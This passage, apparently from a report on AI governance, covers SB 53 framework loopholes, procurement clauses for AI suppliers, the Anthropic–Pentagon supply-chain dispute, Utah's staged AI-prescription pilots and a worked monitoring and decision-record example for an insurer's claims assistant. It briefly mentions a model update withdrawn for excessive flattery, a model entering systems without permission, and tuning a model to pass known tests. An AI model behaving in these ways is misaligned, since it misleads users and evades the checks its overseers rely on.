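Companies can also keep their firmest promises out of the document the law covers. OpenAI's requirement to halt development at the Critical threshold is in its Preparedness Framework but not in the framework it wrote for California and the EU. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Neither fact proves that the law caused the difference between each company's documents. Anthropic was already discussing an end to its promise to pause in January 2025, eight months before SB 53 passed.

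One reply is that SB 53's $1 million penalty is too small to have much effect. Even the smallest company subject to the framework duty, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in that much in under 18 hours. That is true, but it undermines the law as much as the objection, because a penalty too small to make a company write cautiously is also too small to make it delay a valuable launch. A company may worry more about an investigation that forces it to hand over internal documents than about the fine.

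Vague wording does not give complete protection. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's lawsuit relies on what OpenAI told the public about its testing, not only on a framework. A company that moves a promise into a blog post can still face a claim that it misled people. It must also publish its reasons within 30 days when it materially changes its framework, so it can't replace a numerical threshold with vaguer wording without explaining why.

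These replies help only if somebody checks compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to do so, which leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise concludes that SB 53 ensures only that developers disclose their intentions. Supporters see disclosure as a first stage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to set good rules now, and that published frameworks and incident reports will give them the evidence to write better ones. The report adds that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks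 should be.

That choice would deal with most of the problem, because a company can't reduce its legal risk by writing less if the law sets a minimum for what a framework must contain. The EU's Code already does this in part by requiring measurable tiers and a safety margin. California could require every framework to state, for each threshold, the test, the score, the activity that stops and the person who decides. The second developer's promise of "appropriate" safeguards would then be a violation. Companies might respond by choosing lenient numbers, such as a limit of 50% where 5% was achievable, but a regulator or a rival can criticise a number far more easily than a word like "appropriate".

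## What conditions should a buyer set for an AI supplier?

At a minimum, a buyer should have warning before the model changes, a way to test the new version, the right to stop using the service without penalty, and a fallback it has already tested. A contract can secure much of what the law doesn't yet require, but only if the supplier agrees. The fallback matters most, because the buyer can usually arrange it without the supplier's consent, and the other conditions are of little use to a buyer that can't do without the service.

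### What the buyer can't see or control

The company whose AI agent pays invoices may well have bought the agent from a software firm that rents the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The company can't inspect the model's weights or training data. The developer may change the model, or the software firm may change its instructions, and either could invalidate the tests the company based its approval on. The developer may also retire the model, which the software firm can't prevent.

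NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* recommends policies for risks from third-party software and data, regular monitoring of what third parties provide, and contingency plans in case a high-risk third-party system fails. ISO/IEC 42001 has a supplier control that calls for a process to ensure that what an organisation buys fits its approach to responsible AI. Its guidance adds that the organisation should require a supplier to take corrective action if a system doesn't perform as intended. Neither document sets a notice period or specifies who pays when the buyer stops using the system, so a buyer has to look elsewhere for contract wording on these points.

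### Where the usable clauses are

Governments have written most of the published examples of such conditions. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a schedule that a public body can attach to a contract. They are a voluntary working document, though IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes them as fast becoming a source of good practice for private contracts too. Their main weakness is that the buyer must supply the numbers. For example, the annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* complains that the official commentary gives little help with applying the clauses.

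The EU's AI Act will make some terms compulsory further up the supply chain. If a company builds a high-risk system, such as hiring software, on another firm's model, the two will have to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the builder needs to comply with the Act. This duty is among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, and it doesn't protect the employer that buys the finished software.

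The White House memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets rules for how US federal agencies buy AI. Its companion memo tells agencies when to stop using high-impact AI. M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender or renew from 30 September 2025. It exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI that forms part of a national security system. It still appears to be in force, since the OECD's catalogue entry from July, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), mentions no replacement.

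The most detailed American wording comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies. Its clause for contracts involving large language models (LLMs) took effect on 19 October 2026, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause remains GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule.

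### Changes, fixed versions and retirement

A buyer needs enough notice of a new model to test it. Under GSA's clause, a supplier that replaces a model must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy this, because they can't tell from a retirement date whether the replacement can do their work.

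How much time is enough depends on the buyer. Suppose the invoice company needs 10 days to test a new model, 20 to adapt its software and 10 to approve the result:

10 + 20 + 10 = 40 days

Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before it retired one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. A company that needed 40 days to prepare would have had 21 days to spare if it bought directly from Anthropic. If it bought through a software firm, it might have had about 14, because GSA's clause gives a supplier five business days to pass on the developer's retirement notice. With only the 30-day minimum notice, the company would finish ten days late.

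A fixed version protects the buyer from changes to the model until it is retired. The retired model's name included the date 29 September 2025, so customers could rely on the same version for up to 14 months. However, the developer can still change the filters around a fixed model, and the buyer misses later improvements, including safety fixes. M-25-22 encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, or that the supplier go back to the old version if the new one fails.

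Some changes turn out to be harmful only after release. GSA's clause requires the supplier to give notice within seven calendar days of identifying that a material change has weakened a model's safeguards or made its answers less accurate. That notice can come too late to be useful. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering about two days after noticing the problem, so a notice sent on the seventh day would have arrived about five days after the withdrawal.

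### Incidents, evidence and subcontractors

Buyers also need to hear about incidents that affect other customers, because the same fault may affect them next. The EU clauses require the supplier to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, but set no deadline for telling the buyer. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, GSA's clause has a 72-hour deadline, but only for material violations of the clause itself.

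A better trigger for notice would be the model's actions. For example, a contract could require the supplier to notify the buyer within 72 hours of learning that the model, whoever is using it, has entered a system it had no permission to use. A clause triggered only by injury to a person would not cover an event like the Hugging Face breach, just as California's reporting law did not.

Logs let a buyer investigate an incident itself. The EU clauses require the system to record events automatically and the supplier to hand over the logs it holds when the contract ends, but real-time access is optional. A buyer should require real-time access, because the invoice company, for example, would need the logs on the day of a fraudulent payment. For agents, GSA's clause requires a summary of recorded steps, such as which sources the agent consulted. The clause cautions that this summary is "not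 a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so it may not show the buyer why the agent acted as it did.

A supplier's test results are useful background, and later White House guidance requires agencies to obtain documents that include benchmark scores, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. But the buyer's own tests are better evidence for its own use. Under M-25-22, contracts must let agencies test regularly, with data that the supplier should not be able to see. A supplier that had the test cases could tune the model to pass them. GSA's clause also lets the government test the system as its staff use it, which matters because a demonstration may run with different instructions or filters.

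The EU clauses let the buyer audit the supplier "once per calendar year or in relation to any Substantial Modification". The supplier must provide documents, staff for interviews and access to its premises. If it doesn't fix any defects by the date in the auditor's report, it is in default. But a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the supplier planned for it in its original assessment, so a supplier could list frequent model updates in advance and avoid the extra audits. The clauses also let the supplier judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, and a careful buyer would rewrite that sentence.

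An audit of the software firm may reveal little about the developer whose model the firm rents. GSA therefore requires suppliers to impose the clause on subcontractors that handle government data, while the main supplier stays responsible. The main supplier must also use "best efforts" to vet them, whereas the June draft required only due diligence. A private buyer can ask for less and still benefit considerably. It can request a list of every firm that can alter the model or read the data, and notice before the list changes.

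### Stopping, and what to use instead

GSA's clause gives the government "the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with its performance problems, so the final wording favours the buyer. The EU clauses require a "stop" button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state. They leave payment during a stop to the rest of the contract.

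Payment affects when stopping is worthwhile. With a possible loss of $2 million and a stop that costs $50,000 a day, a company breaks even at a 2.5% daily chance of failure. Suppose a fallback cuts the cost of stopping to $10,000 a day, and the contract also excuses the buyer from the supplier's $5,000 daily fee:

with the fallback: $10,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 0.5%

with the fallback and no fee: $5,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 0.25%

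The buyer can then afford to stop at a tenth of the original risk, provided that the fallback doesn't fail in the same way.

A fallback may be an earlier version, a different developer's model, a model that the buyer runs on its own computers, or staff who do the work by hand. Two products with different brands can depend on the same model, so the buyer has to check which model each one uses. The buyer should also run the fallback for a day or two each year, because staff forget how to do the work and software connections break. Under M-25-22, contracts must include terms that make it affordable to change suppliers, such as rights to take data and models elsewhere, and agencies should set criteria, where practicable, for ending their use of a system. The EU clauses have no term on retirement or a fallback.

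Large developers' standard terms vary and change often, but they usually offer less than these public clauses.

| Condition | What the buyer can do with it | Public clause or guidance | Usual standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Test before switching | GSA: old and new models together for 30 or 15 days | Notice of retirement, but little about smaller changes |
| Fixed version | Keep relying on its own tests | M-25-22: return to the old version if the new one fails | Dated versions, until the developer retires them |
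| Incident notice | Decide whether to stop | GSA: 72 hours, for violations of the clause | Notice of breaches of the customer's own data |
| Logs and tests | Investigate and repeat checks | EU: event logs; M-25-22: the buyer's own tests | The customer's own requests and answers, plus published test summaries |
| Audit | Check the supplier's claims | EU: yearly, and after a substantial modification | Certificates and outside auditors' reports |
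| Subcontractor limits | Find out who else can cause a failure | GSA: same terms for those handling government data | A list of firms that process personal data |
| Suspension | Stop at once | GSA: at any time | Freedom to stop, often without a refund of prepaid fees |
| Fallback | Keep working during a stop | NIST: contingency plans | None |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers set conditions too, usually as limits on use. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When they could not agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the administration also ordered all federal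 agencies to stop using the company's technology. An agency that relied on Claude then needed a fallback for a reason unrelated to the model's performance.

The Pentagon used two laws. An analysis in Lawfare explains that one lets it exclude a supplier from defence contracts, while the other can bar a supplier from potentially all federal contracts. Both can also limit the supplier's role in other contractors' supply chains. The analysis identifies only one earlier public use of these powers.

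The main argument for the Pentagon is that a commander can't plan an operation around a tool whose maker may refuse a lawful order or change how the tool behaves. Elected officials and courts are also more accountable than a company for decisions about what the military may do. Even Lawfare, which thought the designation had serious legal problems, accepted that Claude raised some concerns about the supplier's reliability.

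Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that dislikes a product's terms can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company argued that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing, and that every federal contractor with unpopular views faced the same danger. Use limits can also be defended on safety grounds, because a developer may know that its model is too unreliable to choose targets, and restricting access is one of the few safeguards it can apply after a sale. If it must allow every lawful use, it loses that safeguard for uses the law doesn't address.

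The courts disagreed over the two designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. In August the California court found the designation before it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other one by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that continuing to integrate Claude posed a national-security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

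Both rulings can stand because they concern separate decisions under different laws. The government had made that point to the appeals court, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Anthropic disagrees and on 13 October asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

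The Pentagon's worry about dependence applies to any developer that hosts and updates its own model, because the developer can change how the model behaves. A contract could reduce that risk more narrowly by giving the military a fixed version on its own computers and forbidding changes without its consent. Refusals trained into the model would remain, so the Pentagon would still have to test for them or choose another supplier. Meanwhile, other parts of the government kept buying. In October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give agencies a 40% discount on usage, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

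A supplier's use limits work like a stop threshold that the buyer doesn't control. Before depending on the service, a buyer should have the supplier state in writing which uses it forbids, who decides whether a particular use is forbidden, and how much warning it will give before cutting off access. A supplier could reasonably keep the right to stop a dangerous use at once and still agree to 30 days' notice in doubtful cases.

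### When the supplier won't negotiate

Even the US government didn't get everything it wanted. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version capped a supplier's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the order when the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failure. GSA's clause still overrides any conflicting terms of service, a power few private buyers have. A small company usually has to accept those terms as they are.

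A supplier that refuses to change its contract for a small buyer may still answer questions about which model it uses, when that model will be retired and who else handles the data. Buying through a larger organisation can also help, because one negotiator then represents many customers. However, an intermediary can't keep a retired model running, so the buyer should ask to see the developer's own notices.

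The buyer controls most of the remaining protection. It can choose a dated version, pay monthly instead of committing for a year, keep copies of its requests and the answers, and hold the password that cuts the agent off from its bank account. It can also write its own tests. If the invoice company keeps 300 forged emails and needs five minutes to check each result, it can test a new model in 25 hours of staff time, which fits into even a 15-day window. If the agent falls for none of them, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it falls for fewer than 1% of similar emails.

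If a supplier refuses an essential condition, the buyer can limit what it uses the system for. For example, if the supplier won't give notice of model changes, the invoice company might let the agent prepare payments but require a person to approve each one. The company can adopt this rule without anyone's agreement, and relax it if a supplier later offers better terms.

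## What should be monitored after approval, and how is the decision recorded?

An approval holds only for the model, users, tools and cases that the organisation tested. After approval, the organisation should monitor whether any of these have changed and how often the system makes serious mistakes. The decision record should state in advance what would reopen the approval, who would then act and how quickly.

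### What can invalidate an approval

Suppose an insurer rents an AI assistant that decides home and car claims worth less than $5,000. The insurer has tested it and found serious errors in 0.5% of decisions. A serious error means refusing a valid claim or getting a payment wrong by more than $500. Several kinds of change could make the 0.5% figure out of date.

| What changes | Example | How the insurer could notice |
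|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier installs a new version or rewrites its instructions | The supplier's notice, and a fixed set of test claims that runs every night |
| Users or tools | Call-centre staff start using the assistant to advise customers | A rule that someone must approve each new use or permission |
| Inputs | A storm brings a rush of roof claims | Daily counts of each type of claim |
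| Errors | Wrong refusals rise for no obvious reason | Random audits, complaints and appeals |
| Incidents elsewhere | Fraudsters fool the same model at another insurer | The supplier's notices and news reports |
| Age of the evidence | The tests are older than current repair prices | An expiry date on the test results |

Drifting inputs are easy to overlook because the system itself stays the same. Say the assistant makes serious errors in 2.4% of storm claims and 0.4% of all others. When storm claims are 5% of the total:

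5% × 2.4% + 95% × 0.4% = 0.5%

After a bad month, storm claims make up 40%:

40% × 2.4% + 60% × 0.4% = 1.2%

The error rate has more than doubled, although the assistant is as accurate on each type of claim as before. The insurer can see the change in the daily counts before anyone audits any decisions.

### Scheduled and event-driven review

An organisation needs both scheduled reviews, which take place on fixed dates whatever has happened, and event-driven reviews, which start when something changes. If it reviews a system only every six months, a change at a random moment waits three months on average for attention. But an event-driven review starts only if somebody notices the event, so a slow change may never trigger one.

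Anthropic's scheduled review is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Between reports, it has a 30-day duty to analyse a riskier internal model. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A series of small improvements might never require either analysis, because each published analysis raises the level against which Anthropic compares the next model. Anthropic would then have to assess the accumulated change in the scheduled report.

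In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from the previous report's description. It must discuss whether any decision since that report to use a riskier model internally still appears reasonable, given what the company has learned. Other organisations could do the same with little effort, and they would learn whether their approvals tend to be too lenient.

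OpenAI's scheduled review is lighter: every six months, it decides whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models, but it does not promise to reassess them. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice. The second exception depends on a release plan that may change, as OpenAI's plan for GPT-6.1 Astra did.

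The event-driven part is stronger, at least for models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI reassesses the risk and updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or connections to OpenAI's own systems that increase the risk, and a serious incident. When it approves a model, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". Any organisation could start its list of triggers that way, because the people who approve a system usually know which of their assumptions is weakest.

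NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends, in general terms, that organisations plan both continuing monitoring and periodic review, decide how often the reviews take place, and make clear who does them. Organisations should monitor how a system behaves in use and collect reports from users and others it affects. The post-release plan should also cover appeals against the system's decisions, ways to override it, incident response, recovery and change management.

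NIST treats switching off a system as a separate task. It says an organisation should have a working way to override, disconnect or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. The organisation should also plan how to retire a system safely, since other software may depend on it. If severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises stopping development and deployment safely until the organisation can manage the risk. NIST's framework sets no error rate, review interval or time limit for these steps, so each organisation must set its own.

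### Utah's staged oversight

An organisation can also approve a system in stages, supervising it closely at first and less as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with AI that issues prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which its AI prescribes acne creams and other skin treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. The AI uses face scans and a questionnaire to choose from pre-approved treatment plans, and it cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

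Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until about the 500th patient, they review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and after that they check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes fewer physicians but more frequent checks than ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on Nolla's own blog post.

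| Stage | ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription in advance | One physician approves each prescription in advance |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A physician does daily reviews afterwards |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | A physician reviews a sample each week |

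The difference between weekly and monthly sampling matters most in the last stage. A fault that began the day after a monthly review could affect nearly a month's patients before a physician looked at the next sample, compared with a week's patients under weekly sampling.

According to Nolla, the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the AI must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The agreement test is a reasonable filter, because an AI that truly agrees only 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing if each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription. The condition on adverse events is weaker than it looks, because by the rule of three, 500 patients without a serious event show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.6%.

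Agreement can also overstate quality. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept it out of habit, and a disagreement over two similar creams counts the same as a dangerous mistake in the 95% figure. Nolla had already reported agreement above 96% in real cases, so it entered the pilot expecting to pass.

Another Utah pilot, in which a company called Legion renews some psychiatric prescriptions, raises the standard as supervision loosens. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that a clinician must review the first 250 requests in advance, and the AI must agree with the clinician on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. For the next 1,000, which clinicians review afterwards, the standard is 99%. The pilot moves to sampling and to audits after incidents only after that. Raising the standard makes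 sense because a mistake in the later stages reaches the patient before any clinician sees it.

Utah's approvals also expire. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla twelve months and requires it to follow the attached safety plan. The company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm from the AI's output. If a change in the law affects the agreement and the parties can't agree on an amendment, the agreement ends. Federal law still applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needed federal permission first.

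### What should reverse the loosening?

The main objection to staged oversight is that supervision only ever decreases. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the American consumer group Public Citizen, warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" under such designs. Reviewing every case with a side effect partly addresses this, but it depends on someone noticing the problem. A patient prescribed the wrong cream may conclude that acne is hard to treat, and only a random sample would find that case.

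Disputes about reversing a stage are easier to settle when the plan already names the events that trigger a reversal and the person who decides. Utah has already had such a dispute. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter calling for the immediate suspension of a pilot in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued. The law firm Hooper Lundy summarises data in which the reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Continuing the pilot and calling for its suspension are both defensible, since mild incidents are reassuring but a board may reasonably object before anyone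 is badly hurt.

For a pilot like Nolla's, four events would justify going back to advance approval by a physician:

- The company installs a new model or adds a treatment.
- A patient suffers a serious adverse event that the prescription may have caused.
- The patients change, for example because the company starts to accept people with other skin conditions.
- Agreement in the sample falls below a set level.

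The agreement rate that sends the pilot back a stage should be lower than the 95% needed to move forward. If both limits were 95% and the true rate were 96%, a sample of 100 would fall below the limit by chance about a fifth of the time, and the pilot would keep switching between stages. At that true rate, a 90% limit would cause a false reversal in about 0.2% of samples, and it would still detect a fall to 85% about nine times in ten.

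Returning to physician approval should not require proof that the AI was at fault, because a physician can start approving prescriptions again the same day and patients lose little by waiting. The Utah agreement requires all parties to sign any amendment to the safety plan, so it is better to include the conditions for returning from the start than to negotiate them after an accident.

### Auditing the claims assistant

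The insurer's assistant has reached the equivalent of the last stage. It decides 4,000 claims a week, and auditors check a random 400. They decide each claim themselves before they see the assistant's answer. At the normal serious-error rate of 0.5% they expect two serious errors:

400 × 0.5% = 2

The insurer wants to stop if the rate rises to 2%, which would mean eight errors in the sample. It chooses to stop at seven or more.

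When errors are rare and independent, the number in a sample roughly follows the Poisson distribution. If auditors expect λ errors, the chance of finding exactly *k* is:

e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

where *k*! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *k*. With λ = 2, adding up the chances for zero to six errors gives:

e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1.333 + 0.667 + 0.267 + 0.089) = 0.9955

The chance of seven or more is therefore about 0.45%, so the insurer would stop wrongly in one week out of 220, or about once every four years.

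With λ = 8, the chance of six or fewer is 0.313. If the error rate jumps to 2%, the insurer stops in the first week with a chance of about 69%. The chance that it stops within two weeks is:

1 − 0.313² = 0.90, or 90%

Other thresholds would trade false stops against missed ones.

| Stop at | Wrong stops at the normal 0.5% | Stops in the first week if the rate is 1% | Stops in the first week if the rate is 2% |
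|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 5.3% of weeks | 37% | 90% |
| 7 errors | 0.45% of weeks | 11% | 69% |
| 10 errors | 0.005% of weeks | 0.8% | 28% |

Stopping at five would wrongly interrupt the service two or three times a year. By auditing more claims, the insurer could miss fewer necessary stops without making as many false ones. If it audited 800 claims a week with a threshold of ten, it would detect a 2% rate in the first week 96% of the time and stop wrongly in 0.8% of weeks, but it would need twice as many auditors.

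With a threshold of seven, the insurer has only an 11% chance of stopping the assistant in any week if the rate of serious errors only doubles to 1%, so the problem could last for months. The insurer therefore also reviews the approval, without stopping the assistant, if auditors find 15 or more serious errors in four weeks, when they expect eight. A four-week period has a 63% chance of triggering this review if the rate has doubled, and a 1.7% chance if it has not changed.

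All these figures assume that auditors recognise every serious error. If they miss one in five, the chance of stopping in the first week at a 2% rate falls from 69% to 46%. The insurer can measure how often auditors miss serious errors by slipping claims with known errors into the audit.

### The decision record

The record has to be short enough for somebody to use it on a bad morning.

| Item | Entry |
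|---|---|
| Approved use | One dated version of the model, for home and car claims under $5,000 |
| Owner | Claims quality manager, who reports to the chief risk officer |
| Deputy | Audit leader on duty, with the same power to stop |
| Measure | Serious errors in a random 400 of each week's decisions |
| Stop threshold | Seven in one week |
| Review trigger | Fifteen in four weeks, or any change to the model, users or tools |
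| Action | Stop the assistant from deciding claims, and re-examine its refusals from the past two weeks |
| Time limit | One hour after auditors confirm the seventh error; if nobody responds, the software sends all claims to staff |
| Fallback | Sixty staff decide claims by hand, starting with people who have no usable home or car |
| Restart condition | Staff have corrected the cause; the assistant makes no more than ten serious errors on 1,000 past claims; the chief risk officer and the head of claims both agree |
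| Supplier conditions | 30 days to test a new model beside the old one; notice of serious incidents within 72 hours; no fee during a stop |
| Review date | 1 August; the approval lapses on 31 January unless the risk committee renews it |
| Revision log | Version 1.0, 1 February: the risk committee approves the assistant |

The owner doesn't report to the head of claims, whose budget depends on the assistant. Auditors don't need to finish the week's sample before the owner acts, because the seventh error meets the threshold.

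The fallback's capacity determines how long the insurer can sustain a stop. If each of the sixty staff decides 50 claims a week, they get through 3,000 of the 4,000 that arrive each week, and the backlog grows by 1,000 a week. The insurer has to arrange extra help before it needs it, or the backlog will become a reason to restart early.

If the restart test allows up to ten serious errors in 1,000 claims, an assistant back at its normal error rate of 0.5% passes about 99% of the time, while one still at 2% passes about 1% of the time. Allowing no errors would be wrong here, because even at its normal rate the assistant makes about five serious errors in 1,000 claims and would almost never pass. The insurer tests the assistant on past claims that staff have already decided, and does not share them with the supplier.

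### Revising the record after a hailstorm

In May a hailstorm hits a city where the insurer has many customers. Hail claims reach 600 that week, or 15% of all claims, compared with 1% in the original tests. The assistant wrongly refuses 42 of the hail claims because it mistakes fresh dents for old wear.

The auditors find four serious errors among the 60 hail claims in their sample and two among the other 340. The total of six is one below the threshold, so the record does not require a stop. An employee who handles complaints then notices that nine customers have objected to the same sentence in their refusal letters. She tells the quality manager, who sends all hail claims to staff that afternoon.

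The manager was free to do so, because a stop threshold sets when the owner must act and allows earlier action. But the record had failed, because an average across all claims hid a 7% error rate in one type.

A member of the risk committee proposes lowering the threshold from seven to six. That would have caught this storm, but it would more than triple the wrong stops, to about 1.7% of weeks. It could also easily miss the same fault in a smaller storm. The committee makes three other changes instead.

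| Old rule | New rule in version 1.1 | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at seven errors across all claims | Also stop one type of claim at three errors in that type | Stricter | Four hail errors did not require action |
| No rule on the mix of claims | Staff approve every decision on a type whose daily share reaches three times its share in the tests | Stricter | Hail claims rose from 1% to 15% |
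| Staff answer complaints one by one | Five similar complaints in a week start a review the same day | Stricter | An employee found the pattern by chance |

At the normal error rate, a sample of 60 hail claims would contain three or more serious errors in 0.36% of weeks. At the storm's 7% error rate, it would do so 79% of the time. Applying the rule to more claim types produces more false alarms. With ten types and 40 audited claims in each, the insurer would wrongly stop one type in about 1.1% of weeks, which it can tolerate because the other nine continue.

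Staff keep handling hail claims until the assistant makes no more than four serious errors on 200 past hail claims. It would make about one at its normal error rate and about 14 if the fault were uncorrected. Staff also reopen the 600 claims from the storm and pay the people the assistant wrongly refused.

The revision log records the date of version 1.1, the old and new wording, the hailstorm that prompted the change, and the committee's approval. It also includes a test scheduled for 1 July, when staff will replay the storm week in a copy of the system and check that hail claims go to people on the first day. They will then repeat the test with an invented rush of burst-pipe claims after a frost, because a rule that works only for hail would leave the insurer exposed to other kinds of surge.
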